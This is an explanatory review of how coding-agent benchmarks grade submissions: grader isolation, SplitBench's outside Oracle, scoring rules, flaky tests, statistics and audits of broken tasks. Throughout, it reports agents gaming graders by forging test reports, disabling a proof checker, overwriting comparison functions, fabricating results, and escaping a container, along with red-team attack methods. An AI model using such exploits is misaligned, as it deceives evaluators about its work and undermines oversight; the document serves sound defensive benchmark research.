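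Other checks involve trying to break the benchmark. Cuadron and Gupta wrote 20 adversarial submissions, including altered tests and attempts to recover the answers from Git, and required all of them to score zero. They also wrote five unusual but legitimate submissions that had to pass, to check that the grader didn't reject good work for looking suspicious. Yang and colleagues had a strong agent attempt each Zero2Repo task before release and reviewed the run. In one run, they found that the installed programming tools already included the project the agent was supposed to write.

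Bercovich suggests telling an agent to hack the task and then reading what it did, and cites an audit of five public benchmarks for terminal agents that found more than 15% of the tasks could be hacked. Testing a task this way can reveal hacks that its author never considered, but it depends on the ability of the agent used, and a stronger agent may later find hacks that it missed. Cuadron and Gupta therefore also searched 26,355 transcripts from an earlier set of BOBA runs for signs that an agent had defeated the grader, and confirmed no such case.

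## Can submitted code still fake a pass in a fresh container?

Even in a fresh container, the grader usually has to run the submitted code to test it, so that code shares the container with the tests and their report.

In a typical benchmark, the grader starts a test program, which loads the agent's code, calls it and compares the result with the expected value. The test program then writes a list of passes and failures for the grader to read. The agent's code often runs in the same process as the test program, so it can interfere with the comparison or rewrite the list.

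The SWE-bench harness has this weakness because, as Houlamy and colleagues point out, it applies the patch in a fresh container but takes the verdict from the test log. Its developers noted in the code that a patch can print lines that report passing tests, which the harness catches only if the test command also ends with an error. In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) used an automated auditor called BenchJack to build working exploits for all ten agent benchmarks they examined. The exploits reached near-perfect scores on nine of them without solving a single task.

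Besides producing a false report, submitted code can change a tool that the tests depend on or interfere with a later test in the same container. If the grader treats a crash as a pass, code that crashes will pass. *BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which the agent had to prove a theorem in Lean, a language whose proofs a computer can check. The grader took only the agent's patch and rebuilt the project from scratch in an isolated environment. But the patch also switched off part of the proof checker, so an invalid proof got full marks. The isolation worked as designed, but the harmful setting was in the patch that the grader was supposed to accept.

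### What a separate container prevents

Harbor described its separate grading environment as an "additional security boundary", and two studies give an idea of how much protection it adds. For BenchShield, Zheng and colleagues collected 419 exploits that agents had used or attempted in 178 task packages. They then assessed which of these exploits each of six forms of isolation would have made impossible.

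Of the six forms of isolation, a separate environment for the grader did best by a wide margin. Zheng and colleagues define seven conditions for a trustworthy score, and on four of them it closed every recorded route in 82% to 95% of the affected packages. Those four require that the agent can't see protected material, that it can't control the grader's files, that only declared work enters the grading, and that the score comes from a trusted source. None of the six forms helped with two other conditions: a failure must never count as a pass, and the tests must measure what the task asks for.

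These percentages describe routes that agents had already tried. An agent that finds one route closed may look for another, and Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, tested this directly. They moved the graders of 102 Terminal-Bench tasks into separate containers and had models try to pass without doing the work. They then hardened the graders over up to 15 rounds, in which one agent looked for exploits and another repaired them. These are the results for Opus 5:

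| Share of attempts that pass (%) | Shared container | Separate container | After hardening |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Honest attempts | 93.1 | 94.4 | 91.2 |
| Attacks without hints | 69.9 | 30.1 | 12.1 |
| Attacks guided by published exploits | 95.4 | 18.3 | 5.2 |
| Attacks with the grader's code in view | 99.3 | 96.1 | 63.1 |

Separation defeated most of the published exploits, which agrees with the BenchShield estimate. It made almost no difference against an attacker that could read the grader's code. An agent can't normally read hidden tests while it works, so the last row is a worst case. It is still plausible, because many benchmarks publish their graders and a model may have seen them in training.

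Part of the problem was that too many files were copied into the new container. Zeng and colleagues started with a broad list of files to copy, usually including the whole working directory. In one task, this let the agent's own test files replace the genuine ones. When the team hardened the graders without changing the list, 86.6% of the informed attacks still succeeded, compared with 63.1% when the team could also shorten it. This is a reason to copy less, such as only a patch, although the Lean example shows that a patch can be enough for an attack.

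The same task shows why one repair is rarely enough. After the loop had shortened the list, the attacker disabled the function that the tests used to compare values. The repairing agent wrote a replacement, and the attacker overwrote that too. Later attacks skipped tests or ended the run early. Three informed attacks all failed against the final version but had all succeeded against a version repaired only once.

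Repairs can also make honest attempts fail. Zeng and colleagues accepted a repair only if known good solutions still passed and a fresh agent could still solve the task. Without these checks, the success rate of informed attacks fell further, to 57.5%, but only 71.2% of honest attempts passed.

### Keeping the expected answers outside

Hardening leaves the verdict in the container where the agent's code runs. With SplitBench, Houlamy and colleagues move it out. Their example is DeepSWE's string-slicing task, in which the language's interpreter should return `"ace"` for `"abcdef"[::2]`. In the original benchmark, one test file holds the expression, the expected value and the comparison, and it runs alongside the agent's code. SplitBench separates them in five steps:

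1. When the agent has stopped, SplitBench collects the files it changed in the directories meant for its work. These files are the candidate. Here they include the interpreter's source code but not its test files or compiled files.
2. SplitBench copies the candidate into a fresh copy of the original image and builds the interpreter.
3. A trusted component called the Oracle, which alone holds the expected answers, sends a challenge. The challenge lists expressions to evaluate, such as `"abcdef"[::2]`, without their results.
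4. A small program called the adapter runs the interpreter on each expression and returns the values, which form the observation. The adapter contains no expected answers and makes no judgement about the values.
5. SplitBench checks the form and size of the observation. The Oracle, running outside the container, then compares each value with the expected one.

The expected answer never enters the test environment, though a correct interpreter will compute `"ace"` there. If the agent's code takes over the adapter, it can return any value, but claiming that the test passed is useless. It has to return the right result for each of 109 inputs, including `"ace"` for this expression, `"fedcba"` for the reversed string and an error for a step of zero. The agent has stopped by the time the inputs arrive, and the container has no network connection, so the code can't get outside help. Unless the agent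 already knows the published tests, the most practical way to produce all these values is probably to build the feature.

SplitBench runs each group of tests in a new environment because one test can invalidate another. Houlamy and colleagues found a Terminal-Bench task that tests a program first in Python and then in C, so the Python half could replace the compiled C half before the grader reached it. SplitBench also counts a crash, a timeout or a malformed observation as a failure. This addresses one of the two conditions that isolation alone did not improve in the BenchShield analysis.

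Some tasks are easier to grade because the agent delivers data and the grader doesn't have to run any submitted code. In a Terminal-Bench chess task, the Oracle reads the moves that the agent wrote to a file. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) uses a grader outside the sandbox that recomputes the expected outputs on hidden data. In one run, an agent made up the accuracy figures for a machine-learning model and submitted an empty model file. A checker that the agent could read accepted the submission, but the recomputation exposed it. Thaman's grader works only for that benchmark's own tasks, whereas SplitBench can reuse existing benchmarks' tests.

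Harbor has since added a lighter option, the Rewardkit Worker, which runs submitted code under an account with few rights. Houlamy and colleagues explain that the expected answers stay in the same container, protected by file permissions, much like BOBA's hidden tests. Each task's author also has to decide whether to use the Worker and which results to trust. The Worker is probably easier to adopt than SplitBench, but a mistake in the permissions could expose the answers.

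### Do converted tasks still give the same grades?

A secure grader is of little use if it grades work differently from the original. Houlamy and colleagues tried to convert every task in Terminal-Bench 2.0 and DeepSWE v1.1 while keeping the original instructions and tests. They converted 68 of the 89 Terminal-Bench tasks and 112 of the 113 DeepSWE tasks, or 180 of 202 in total. AI agents did most of the work, at a median cost of about $10 per task. One agent wrote each conversion and another reviewed it. The reviewers asked for changes to 173 conversions and found at least one security problem in 67 tasks.

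Two coding agents, running Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT 6.1 Sol, then attempted the converted tasks. The original grader and SplitBench graded the same files and agreed in 1,356 of 1,374 comparisons (98.7%). In five of the 18 disagreements, the original tests crashed and the original grader counted them as passed. In another 12, the agent had changed or added test files, which the original grader ran and SplitBench ignored. The last disagreement came from a program whose behaviour depended on timing.

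The comparison leaves out seven submissions that SplitBench refused because two conversions didn't accept one kind of file link. Houlamy and colleagues call this an error in the conversions. Counting all seven as disagreements would lower the agreement only to 98.2%.

### What got through

Houlamy and colleagues tested the security of the converted tasks by telling Claude Opus 5.5 to get a passing verdict on each one without solving it. The model attempted each task twice, once with information only about the task and SplitBench's general design, and once with the adapter and the Oracle's code as well. It never saw the expected answers. Its own safeguards stopped 53 of the 360 attempts, leaving 307.

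| Outcome | General design only | Grading code as well |
|---|---:|---:|
| Completed attempts | 139 | 168 |
| Rejected | 117 | 126 |
| Passed through weak tests | 14 | 33 |
| Passed on answers already public | 7 | 5 |
| Passed with a faked implementation | 0 | 3 |
| Passed through a conversion error | 1 | 1 |
| Passed through a flaw in SplitBench | 0 | 0 |

In total, 64 attempts passed without solving the task. SplitBench keeps the original benchmark's tests, and 47 of these attempts, on 34 tasks, exploited tests that were already too weak. One such test looked for the correct number anywhere in the agent's answer file, so a file containing millions of numbers passed.

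The three faked implementations are a more serious problem for the design. In one, the agent's code passed the work to an existing library that already had the requested feature. In another, it replaced a function in the adapter with one that gave the right responses while the library under test stayed broken. In the third, it stopped the tests from running and wrote the observation itself. The tests expected outcomes such as an error or a blocked call, so the agent could work out what to write from the task and the Oracle's code.

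Houlamy and colleagues don't count these as flaws in SplitBench, since the Oracle is only meant to check values and cannot tell how the code produced them. That's a reasonable distinction, but in the third case a forged observation still earned a pass. Their statement that code in full control of the test environment "cannot forge a pass" is too strong, because keeping the expected answers outside that environment offers little protection when an attacker can predict them.

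The 307 attempts exposed no framework flaws, which is encouraging, but they can't rule out a rare one. Even if the attempts were independent, a true success rate of around 1% would still be compatible with this result. The attacker was also told not to escape its container or attack the network components, whose code Houlamy and colleagues reviewed separately.

The study included only conversions that rejected every attack the converting agents had written for them. SplitBench was therefore guaranteed to accept none of these 429 attacks, of which the original graders accepted 230. In a smaller but more informative test, 71 of 96 completed attacks on the original tasks fooled the original grader, and SplitBench rejected 55 of those 71 submissions. This test also somewhat favors SplitBench, because the attacker had designed its submissions to fool a different grader.

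The attacker on SplitBench passed in 25% of its completed attempts when it could see the grading code. The corresponding figure for the hardened graders in Zeng and colleagues' study was 63.1%. The gap doesn't measure the benefit of moving the verdict out of the container, because Zeng and colleagues let their attacker read the test scripts, which usually contain the expected answers, and the two studies used different models and tasks.

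### Regression tests, services and speed

A clean pass also requires the regression tests to pass, and SplitBench protects these results less well. A DeepSWE task may have thousands of regression tests, and rewriting each one to return values would be a lot of work. In 87 of the 112 DeepSWE conversions, SplitBench therefore accepts the regression results as the original test program reports them. An agent can't pass such a task by forgery alone, because the Oracle still checks the requested feature by value. But it could build the feature, break something else and forge the regression results to hide the damage.

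SplitBench copies files, so it can't grade a task whose result is a running service. It also can't grade speed targets, because the agent's code controls the environment where speed would be measured. These two limits account for seven of the excluded Terminal-Bench tasks. Another seven needed special privileges or system paths, or put their results outside the directories that SplitBench collects.

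Speed measurements are difficult to protect by other means too. Zeng and colleagues hardened 53 tasks from KernelBench, a benchmark for writing faster programs for graphics processors, and moved the timing into a separate process. Attacks by Opus 5 without hints no longer succeeded, but when it could read the grader's code, 81.1% of its attacks still did.

Where isolation can't prevent a shortcut, an evaluator can look for signs that an agent used one. BenchShield does this by combining the agent's actions with infrastructure records, such as which files entered the grading and where the score came from. Zheng and colleagues tested it on 144 runs, including honest runs on exploitable tasks and replays of known exploits. It gave a verdict on 126 of them, and 96% of those verdicts were correct. It never cleared a run that contained an exploit, but it labeled three honest runs as violations.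 A model given only the transcript and the task's result was right 36% of the time. Since the exploits were replays, these figures may not hold for new methods.

### How far "structurally unreachable" holds

An ordinary fresh container can make it impossible to alter the tests in advance if the harness restores the originals, but submitted code could still forge the test report. This applies to Zero2Repo and SWE-Bench Pro V2, which both run submitted code beside their tests. A pass on either benchmark therefore rests partly on the assumption that the code didn't interfere with its grading, or that someone would have noticed if it had.

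SplitBench's design also prevents an agent from passing the requested feature's tests merely by reporting that they passed. This holds even if the agent's code controls the whole test environment, but it depends on several assumptions.

Submitted code must not be able to escape the container. During OpenAI's incident in July 2026, agents used a known flaw in the Linux kernel to escape a container and take full control of the machine. Houlamy and colleagues acknowledge that such an attack would defeat every boundary in SplitBench, which runs on ordinary Docker containers. A virtual machine would be harder to escape, but it wouldn't prevent a false test report, because submitted code can forge one without escaping.

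The trusted software, including the part written for each task, must be free of serious mistakes. In one conversion, a reviewer found that a submission could exhaust the host's memory by reporting a huge number. In another, the attacker read the answer in a comment in the Oracle's code. The reviewing agent had approved that conversion, so Houlamy and colleagues recommend that a person check each conversion unless the benchmark has gone through a full round of attacks.

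The expected answers also have to be secret and hard to guess. The tests for Terminal-Bench and DeepSWE are public, so an agent may already know the values the Oracle checks for. When a test accepts any error, an attacker may not need to know the answer in advance.

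## Which tests must pass, and how do they become a score?

A benchmark's scoring rule turns the list of passed and failed tests into a score. The strictest rule gives credit only when every test passes. Other rules give credit for each test that passes. The choice of rule can change which agent scores highest.

### The all-suites rule

Suppose a task has V visible tests, H hidden tests and G regression tests, and a submission passes v, h and g of them. Under the all-suites rule:

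score = 1 if v = V, h = H and g = G, and at least one test ran; otherwise score = 0

The average score over all tasks is the share of tasks solved. The main alternative is to score each task by the fraction of tests passed, (v + h + g) / (V + H + G).

The hidden and regression suites catch different faults, as the example below shows. The grader also reruns the original visible tests in the fresh container. The agent could run these tests itself, but one may have passed only because the agent edited it or installed a package that the fresh container lacks. A visible test may also check a requirement that no hidden test does.

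### A worked example

Imagine a scheduling program that accepts a delay in seconds, such as "90". The agent has to make it accept durations such as "1h30m" as well. The task has 6 visible, 10 hidden and 40 regression tests, 56 in all, and five agents submit the following work:

| Submission | Visible (of 6) | Hidden (of 10) | Regression (of 40) | All-suites score | All tests passed (%) | Hidden tests passed (%) |
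|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Correct solution | 6 | 10 | 40 | 1 | 100 | 100 |
| Handles little beyond the visible examples | 6 | 2 | 40 | 0 | 85.7 | 20 |
| Handles durations but breaks some plain numbers | 6 | 10 | 33 | 0 | 87.5 | 100 |
| Correct except that it rejects "0m" | 6 | 9 | 40 | 0 | 98.2 | 90 |
| Empty patch | 0 | 0 | 40 | 0 | 71.4 | 0 |

An agent that does nothing passes 71.4% of the tests because the old behaviour still works. Code that barely generalises beyond the visible examples passes 85.7%. Counting only the hidden tests lowers both scores, but the submission that broke plain numbers then gets full marks. The all-suites rule rejects all four faulty submissions, but the one that mishandles "0m" gets the same score as the empty patch.

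### Runs without a full set of results

If no tests run, none of them fail, so a grader that only looks for failures would pass the submission. This happened by accident on some small test files in SWE-Bench Pro, where the test program started up to 128 parallel workers and crashed with the message "no tests ran". Dan and colleagues fixed this by limiting it to four workers. To avoid passing such runs, Zero2Repo gives credit only if the report shows at least one test ran and every test passed. SWE-bench's fixed list of required tests is safer because it also shows when only part of the suite has run.

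Zero2Repo scores timeouts and missing submissions as zero, but infrastructure errors need different treatment because a crashed server is no evidence about the agent's code. Yang and colleagues record such errors separately from failures of the submitted code, but their results still include a zero for one run whose hidden tests were interrupted.

Leaving such runs out of the average could let an agent escape a bad grade. *Tencent WorkBuddy Bench* (Cai, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark that covers office work as well as code, and a language model grades part of each office task. If that model can't return any grade, for example because its input was too long, the run drops out of the average. The input includes material from the agent's own files, so an agent could cause this failure by writing too much. It would be safer to repeat the run, and to exclude it only when the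 agent can't have caused the problem.

### The cost of flaky tests

A flaky test sometimes passes and sometimes fails on the same code. Suppose each of the 56 tests in the example fails a correct solution at random once in 1,000 runs. A correct solution would then have a 0.999^56, or about 94.6%, chance of passing them all. An agent that solved every such task would score about 94.6% under the all-suites rule, and 99.9% if the benchmark counted the fraction of tests passed.

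The loss grows with the number of tests. Zero2Repo's largest suite has 585 tests, and at the same failure rate a correct solution would pass all of them 56% of the time.

The calculation assumes that all tests are equally unreliable and fail independently. In practice, a few tests, such as those that depend on timing, probably cause most of the flakiness, and a builder can find and remove them. Careful builders seem able to keep the problem small. In Dan and colleagues' main results, Opus 5 failed only four of the 642 tasks in SWE-Bench Pro V2, so flaky tests can't have lowered its score by more than about 0.6 percentage points.

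The usual way to find flaky tests is to run the reference solution several times and drop any test that doesn't pass every time. Rare failures are hard to catch this way. In the example, ten full runs would reveal a failure only about 43% of the time.

Requiring fewer tests also helps. In 16 tasks from the original SWE-Bench Pro, the list of required tests named a whole file, so one unrelated or flaky failure in that file would fail a correct patch. Dan and colleagues discarded those tasks. In another 253 tasks, they limited the grader to testing the relevant packages instead of the whole repository, which removed timeouts and out-of-memory failures.

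An evaluator could instead rerun a failed test and accept a later pass, but this would also accept submitted code with bugs that only sometimes cause a failure.

### Trying the rule on known answers

Before release, a benchmark builder can check that the grader passes the reference solution and fails an empty patch. For Zero2Repo, Yang and colleagues also add deliberate defects to a working solution and require each defective version to score zero.

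A benchmark with partial credit needs to limit the score an agent can get by doing nothing. Cai and colleagues accept a coding task only if the untouched workspace scores at most 0.3 and the reference solution scores 1.0. The scheduling task would fail this check if all 56 tests counted equally, because an empty patch would score 0.714.

*ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) applies the check to each test separately. The agent gets a compiled program that it can run but not read, and must write new source code that behaves the same way. The benchmark discards any test that the original program doesn't pass reliably or that a dummy program passes. Before this step, an automatic check for weak tests had already cut the average share of tests that a dummy could pass from 18.5% to 3.7%.

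Checking that the reference solution passes the tests and an empty patch fails them catches only gross errors. A different correct solution may still fail, and half-finished work may still pass.

### All or nothing, or partial credit?

For Zero2Repo, Yang and colleagues publish the share of tests that each run passed, so anyone can rescore the runs under another rule. The table does this for the five combinations of model and scaffold that solved the most of its 17 tasks:

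| Model and scaffold | Tasks with all tests passed | Tasks with at least 95% passed | Average share of tests passed (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-6 Astra, Codex | 15 | 17 | 99.8 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, OpenCode | 14 | 16 | 99.6 |
| GPT-6 Astra, OpenCode | 12 | 17 | 99.7 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Code | 11 | 17 | 99.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Code | 10 | 17 | 99.3 |

With a 95% threshold, the second-place agent falls to last and the other four tie. The agents barely differ in the average share of tests they pass. Across all 306 runs in the study, the 95% threshold would raise the success rate from 43.8% to 69.9%.

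The case for the strict rule is that a single failed test may point to a fundamental flaw, as Yang, Lieret and colleagues warn. They also warn that the share of tests passed doesn't reliably measure how much of a program works, and recommend using that share only to compare models. Their main measure, "resolved", requires a submission to pass every test and not be flagged for cheating.

However, a strict rule is uninformative when the tasks are too hard for every agent. In ProgramBench's first results, from May 2026, none of the nine models resolved any of the 200 tasks. Yang, Lieret and colleagues therefore also reported how often each model "almost" resolved a task by passing at least 95% of its tests. Opus 4.7 did so on 3.0% of tasks, and six of the nine models never did. This threshold is generous, since a program could fail 38 of the median task's 770 tests and still qualify.

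WorkBuddy Bench uses partial credit for its main coding score. Cai and colleagues take the fraction of hidden tests passed on each of 80 tasks, then average over the tasks and over three runs. With one scaffold, Opus 4.8 scored 74.43 out of 100, which means it passed about 74% of the tests on an average task. The share of tasks it solved completely could be much lower.

One of their examples shows why partial credit can be useful. A task asks for a description of a web interface, and each of a dozen checks tests one field. A model wrote a sensible description but left out one or two required fields, so it lost the credit that depended on them. Under an all-or-nothing rule, it would have scored the same as an agent that edited the wrong files.

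Partial credit also depends on how many tests someone happened to write for each behaviour. If 20 tests check the same error message and one checks whether the program saves its data, the error message counts 20 times as much. The company Vetto tries to correct this in *ProgramBench Vetted*, its 50-task version of the benchmark. AI models generate tests for each program in up to 15 separate attempts, and the builders then remove duplicates and tests that others already cover. Vetto reports the resolved rate, the almost-resolved rate and the average reward together, which seems the most sensible choice because each is informative at a different level of ability.

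The top entry can also differ from one measure to another. The leaderboard on Snorkel AI's *Software Engineering* page lists three solve rates, labelled strict, iso and core. Among the top nine entries, GPT-6 Astra has the highest strict rate, GPT-5.6 Sol the highest iso rate and Opus 5.5 the highest core rate. GPT-5.6 Sol's strict, iso and core rates are 14.29%, 32.14% and 70.92%.

### One try or several

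Because results vary between runs, some benchmarks run each task more than once. Snorkel AI (2026) uses three measures on its Senior SWE-Bench leaderboard:

- pass@1 is the share of tasks solved on a single try.
- pass@3 is the share solved on at least one of three tries.
- pass^3 is the share solved on all three.

If an agent has the same chance p of solving every task and its tries are independent, pass@3 is 1 − (1 − p)³ and pass^3 is p³. With p = 0.8, these are 99.2% and 51.2%. But an agent that always solves four fifths of the tasks and never solves the rest scores 80% on pass@1, pass@3 and pass^3. The gap between the measures therefore shows how much of the failure comes from chance and how much from tasks the agent can't do.

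Kryukov and Petrov's (2026) test on the web framework Ruby on Rails produced results close to the second pattern. Claude Fable 5.1 passed 58 of 63 runs (92%) and solved 20 of the 21 tasks at least once. Assuming three runs per task, the unsolved task accounts for three of the five failed runs. The other two failures fell on one or two tasks, so the agent solved 18 or 19 tasks every time. Its pass^3 would then be 86% or 90%, compared with 78% if the failures had been spread at random.

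If an agent will work unattended, pass^3 matters more because it measures whether the agent is dependable. A high pass@3 helps only if someone can tell which of the three attempts is right, and ordinary work has no hidden tests to check them.

Repeating every run is expensive, and many benchmarks don't do it. Zero2Repo and ProgramBench both report one run per task. In *Thoughts on ProgramBench Part 1*, the blogger nickcheng0921 (2026) criticises this and suspects that results vary more as runs get longer. The criticism is fair, although repeating 1,800 long runs would have cost a lot.

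### How certain is a pass rate?

A pass rate is an estimate based on a limited number of tasks. A 95% confidence interval gives the range of underlying rates that are reasonably compatible with the result. Dan and colleagues use the Wilson interval. For a pass rate p on n tasks, its two ends are:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

The simpler textbook formula, p ± z√(p(1 − p)/n), gives an interval of zero width when an agent passes every task, as if its true pass rate were certain to be 100%. The Wilson interval still has width in that case, which matters now that scores are close to the maximum.

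On the 642 tasks of SWE-Bench Pro V2, Opus 5 scored 99.4%, with an interval from 98.4% to 99.8%, and Fable 5.1 scored 99.1%, with an interval from 98.0% to 99.6%. These intervals overlap so much that the benchmark can't show which model is better. It does show that both are better than Haiku 5.5, whose interval runs from 84.4% to 89.6%.

Smaller benchmarks leave much more room for chance. On Zero2Repo's 17 tasks, the same formula gives a range of 66% to 97% for GPT-6 Astra with Codex, which solved 15, and 36% to 78% for Sonnet 5.5 with Claude Code, which solved 10. Both agents attempted the same tasks, so a task-by-task comparison is better. GPT-6 Astra solved six tasks that Sonnet 5.5 failed, and Sonnet 5.5 solved one that GPT-6 Astra failed. If the two were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about one time in eight. The strict rule spreads these agents' scores out, but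 some of that spread may be due to chance.

Repeated runs of the same task tend to succeed or fail together, so they narrow the interval less than the same number of independent runs would. If Fable 5.1's 63 Rails runs were independent, the interval would be 83% to 97%. If the three runs of each task always agreed, there would be only 21 independent results, and the interval would be 73% to 98%. The correct interval is somewhere between these two. These intervals don't account for faulty tests or the effect of different prompts.

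### Publishing an audit trail

Most people who use a score see none of this. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, imagines an engineering director who reads "70% on SWE-bench Verified" in a sales presentation and reorganises a team around the model. The director doesn't know that the model may have seen some of the tasks in training, or that some tests required things the task descriptions didn't mention.

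Ganhotra proposes the rule "no leaderboard without an audit trail". Whoever publishes a score should explain how people reviewed the benchmark and what they removed, which unstated details the tests require, what they did about leaked answers and how much uncertainty remains. The publisher should also report a separate score for any part of the benchmark that is cleaner than the rest. The same rule would apply to companies' internal benchmarks. When OpenAI released GPT-5.5, for example, it reported 73.1% on its internal Expert-SWE test without disclosing what the test contains.

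In July 2026, OpenAI found that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's public tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark. But Ganhotra points out that OpenAI didn't publish which tasks it had judged broken, so nobody could use its audit to recalculate old scores without those tasks.

A full trail takes a lot of work. Dan and colleagues needed 23 engineers and 404 hours to review the flagged tasks in SWE-Bench Pro. Publishing a list of the unstated details that the tests require would also reveal part of the hidden tests. A builder can resolve this by adding those details to the task instructions, where every agent can see them.

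The proposal would be stronger if it also covered the scoring rule. A reader needs to know which tests had to pass, what happened to runs that timed out or crashed, and how many times each agent tried. Results for each task and run would be even more useful, because readers could apply a different scoring rule to them, as with the Zero2Repo runs above. Publishing these results takes little extra work and doesn't reveal the tests.

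## Do the hidden tests check what the task asks for?

A secure grader can show that code passed the tests, but the tests may not match the task. Dan and colleagues call a task valid if every solution that satisfies the instruction passes and every other solution fails. An invalid task can produce false failures, in which correct work fails, usually because the tests require something the instruction doesn't mention. It can also produce false passes, in which wrong or incomplete work passes because the tests don't cover the faulty part.

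An agent in a hidden-test benchmark can't read the tests or ask a colleague whether they are right, as a programmer could in ordinary development. Any mismatch between the instruction and the tests therefore counts against the agent, even if its change is correct.

### Hidden tests and hidden requirements

*RELIC* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) audits CooperBench, a benchmark in which agents build pairs of features that affect each other. The paper judges each task by the principle that "test instances may be hidden, but task requirements should not be".

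If the instruction asks a program to handle all valid JSON, the hidden tests may use any valid JSON file, including one the agent has never seen. But in one CooperBench task, the instruction asks for JSON and CSV support and the tests also require YAML, so an agent that does only what was asked fails. In another task, the instruction names a setting `compress`, but the tests call it `compression`. A third asks for error handling, but its tests accept only the exact message "Editing failed".

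A benchmark can fairly leave a requirement unstated if a careful reader would infer it, though careful readers will sometimes disagree about what can be inferred. *OCTAVE* (2026), a benchmark for writing browser games, gives the agent six requirements and withholds four more, which cover matters such as edge cases and must follow naturally from the task description. If a game has a shop, for example, a competent programmer will stop players from spending money they don't have.

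These judgements can change a ranking. Du and colleagues excluded 183 of CooperBench's 652 feature pairs. Before the exclusions, on the pairs that had results, their own system, RELIC, solved 63.0% and a rival called Team solved 63.5%. After the exclusions, RELIC solved 79.1% and Team 74.4%. Team had passed 54 of the excluded pairs, which suggests that many of them could be passed. Du and colleagues audited the pairs while RELIC's runs were under way, so an independent check is desirable. They list the reason for every exclusion, which makes such a check possible.

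### OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro

An audit led OpenAI to withdraw its recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro. An automatic filter first flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks, and OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes two separate reviews of those 286. In one, AI agents inspected the repositories and ran tests, and a researcher made the final decision. This review classified 200 tasks (27.4% of the benchmark) as broken. In the other, five software engineers reviewed each task and classified 249 (34.1%) as broken.

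OpenAI sorted the defects into four kinds:

- Overly strict tests demand details of the implementation that the instruction doesn't specify.
- Underspecified instructions omit requirements that the tests enforce and that a reader couldn't reasonably infer.
- Low-coverage tests check too little of the requested feature, so an incomplete solution can pass.
- Misleading instructions contradict the tests or point the agent towards the wrong behaviour.

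In one task with a misleading instruction, the agent has to write a table of contents as text. The instruction's example begins with one space, but the hidden tests require two, so an agent that copies the example exactly will fail.

Low-coverage tests cause false passes, while the other defects mainly cause false failures. The engineers labeled low coverage as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, and the pipeline did so in 4.1%. Both reviews covered only the tasks the filter had flagged, so they would have missed any weak tests in other tasks.

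A model can sometimes pass a broken task. OpenAI reports that frontier models reached 80.3% on the benchmark. If 27.4% of the tasks were broken, only 72.6% were sound, so a model with that score must have passed broken tasks amounting to at least 7.7% of the benchmark. By the pipeline's count, low test coverage could explain at most 4.1 percentage points of this. In the remaining cases, the model passed the tests despite a faulty specification, perhaps by guessing well, remembering the original fix or copying it from the web.

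### Repairing the instructions

For SWE-Bench Pro V2, Dan and colleagues repaired 391 of the 731 tasks and discarded 89, so their revision affected 480 tasks in all. They counted each task once, under its main defect:

| Defect | Repaired | Discarded |
|---|---:|---:|
| Tests require something the instruction doesn't state | 119 | 22 |
| Instruction contradicts the tests | 10 | 5 |
| Instruction gives away part of the solution or tests | 18 | 4 |
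| Tests are too weak | 1 | 33 |
| Grading setup or container is faulty | 228 | 19 |
| Miscellaneous | 15 | 6 |
| Total | 391 | 89 |

Just over half of these tasks had problems with the grading setup or container. Another 190 tasks, or 26% of the original benchmark, had unstated requirements, contradictions or weak tests. That is close to the 27.4% from OpenAI's pipeline, though the two teams may have picked out different tasks.

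The engineers required each instruction to state any new behaviour that a hidden test checks, but not how the reference solution implements it. They didn't edit tests to match an instruction, because weakening a test changes what the benchmark measures. If the fault was in the tests, they normally discarded the task. They changed only one test, by adding a check.

For example, one task uses vuls, a program that scans computers for security weaknesses. The agent has to make vuls list the applications installed on a Mac. One hidden test supplies an application whose name fields can't be read, in a folder called `Sample.app`, and passes only if vuls reports the name as `Sample`. The reference solution gets this name by removing `.app` from the folder's name.

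The original instruction didn't mention removing `.app` and told the agent to preserve names exactly, apart from spaces at the ends. Some agents reported `Sample.app`, which was a reasonable reading of the instruction, and others reported the error text from the unreadable field. No run passed. The repaired instruction tells the agent to use the folder name without `.app` and to leave unreadable fields empty. All five systems then passed the unchanged test.

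Dan and colleagues accepted a revised instruction only if a second engineer, who had not seen the original task or the reference solution, used it to write code that passed the hidden tests. This check can catch an instruction that makes sense only to someone who already knows the answer, but it tries only one solution, so it can't show that every correct solution would pass. SWE-Bench Pro Verified, a separate repair of the benchmark, relied on trial runs by models instead. Those runs are weaker evidence about the wording, because a model may pass by reproducing a memorized copy of the original fix.

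Clarifying an instruction can also make a task too easy. One original instruction told the agent which error-handling block to edit, and the engineers replaced this with a description of the errors the code should raise. *SWE-Proof* (2026), which asks models to fix real bugs and supply machine-checked proofs, reports that for a minority of its tasks, no specification can cover everything the hidden tests check without revealing the fix. Dan and colleagues discarded tasks like these, where the tests checked how the reference solution happened to be written.

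### Breaking the reference solution on purpose

Weak tests are harder to notice because they produce passes, which people have little reason to investigate. Benchmark builders can look for them with mutation testing, which uses deliberate defects like those in Zero2Repo's checks. The builder introduces one fault into a correct solution and runs the tests on the faulty copy, called a mutant. The suite catches the mutant if any test fails; otherwise the mutant survives, and the suite probably has a gap.

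In the scheduling task from the previous section, a builder could change the correct solution so that it ignores minutes, treating "1h30m" as one hour. If the hidden tests contained only whole hours, this mutant would pass, and the builder would know to add a test with minutes. Someone still has to review the mutants that pass, because some changes don't affect what the program does and should pass.

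La, Jo and colleagues (2026) applied this method to *GameEngineBench*, a benchmark of 110 tasks in which the agent adds a missing feature to an Unreal Engine project. They made 567 mutants from the reference solutions of 72 tasks. The tests caught 550 (97.0%), and most of the other 17 survived because no check or test input could distinguish them from the reference solution. The tests would probably catch a smaller share of new faults, since La and colleagues had used the same mutants to find and repair weak tests.

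In 67 of the mutants, the fault affected how the game shares information between computers. For example, a server might reduce a player's health without the change reaching the other players. The tests caught 65 of these mutants, but caught 51 of those only because a test checked the game on another player's side. Tests of the damage calculation alone would have missed this kind of fault.

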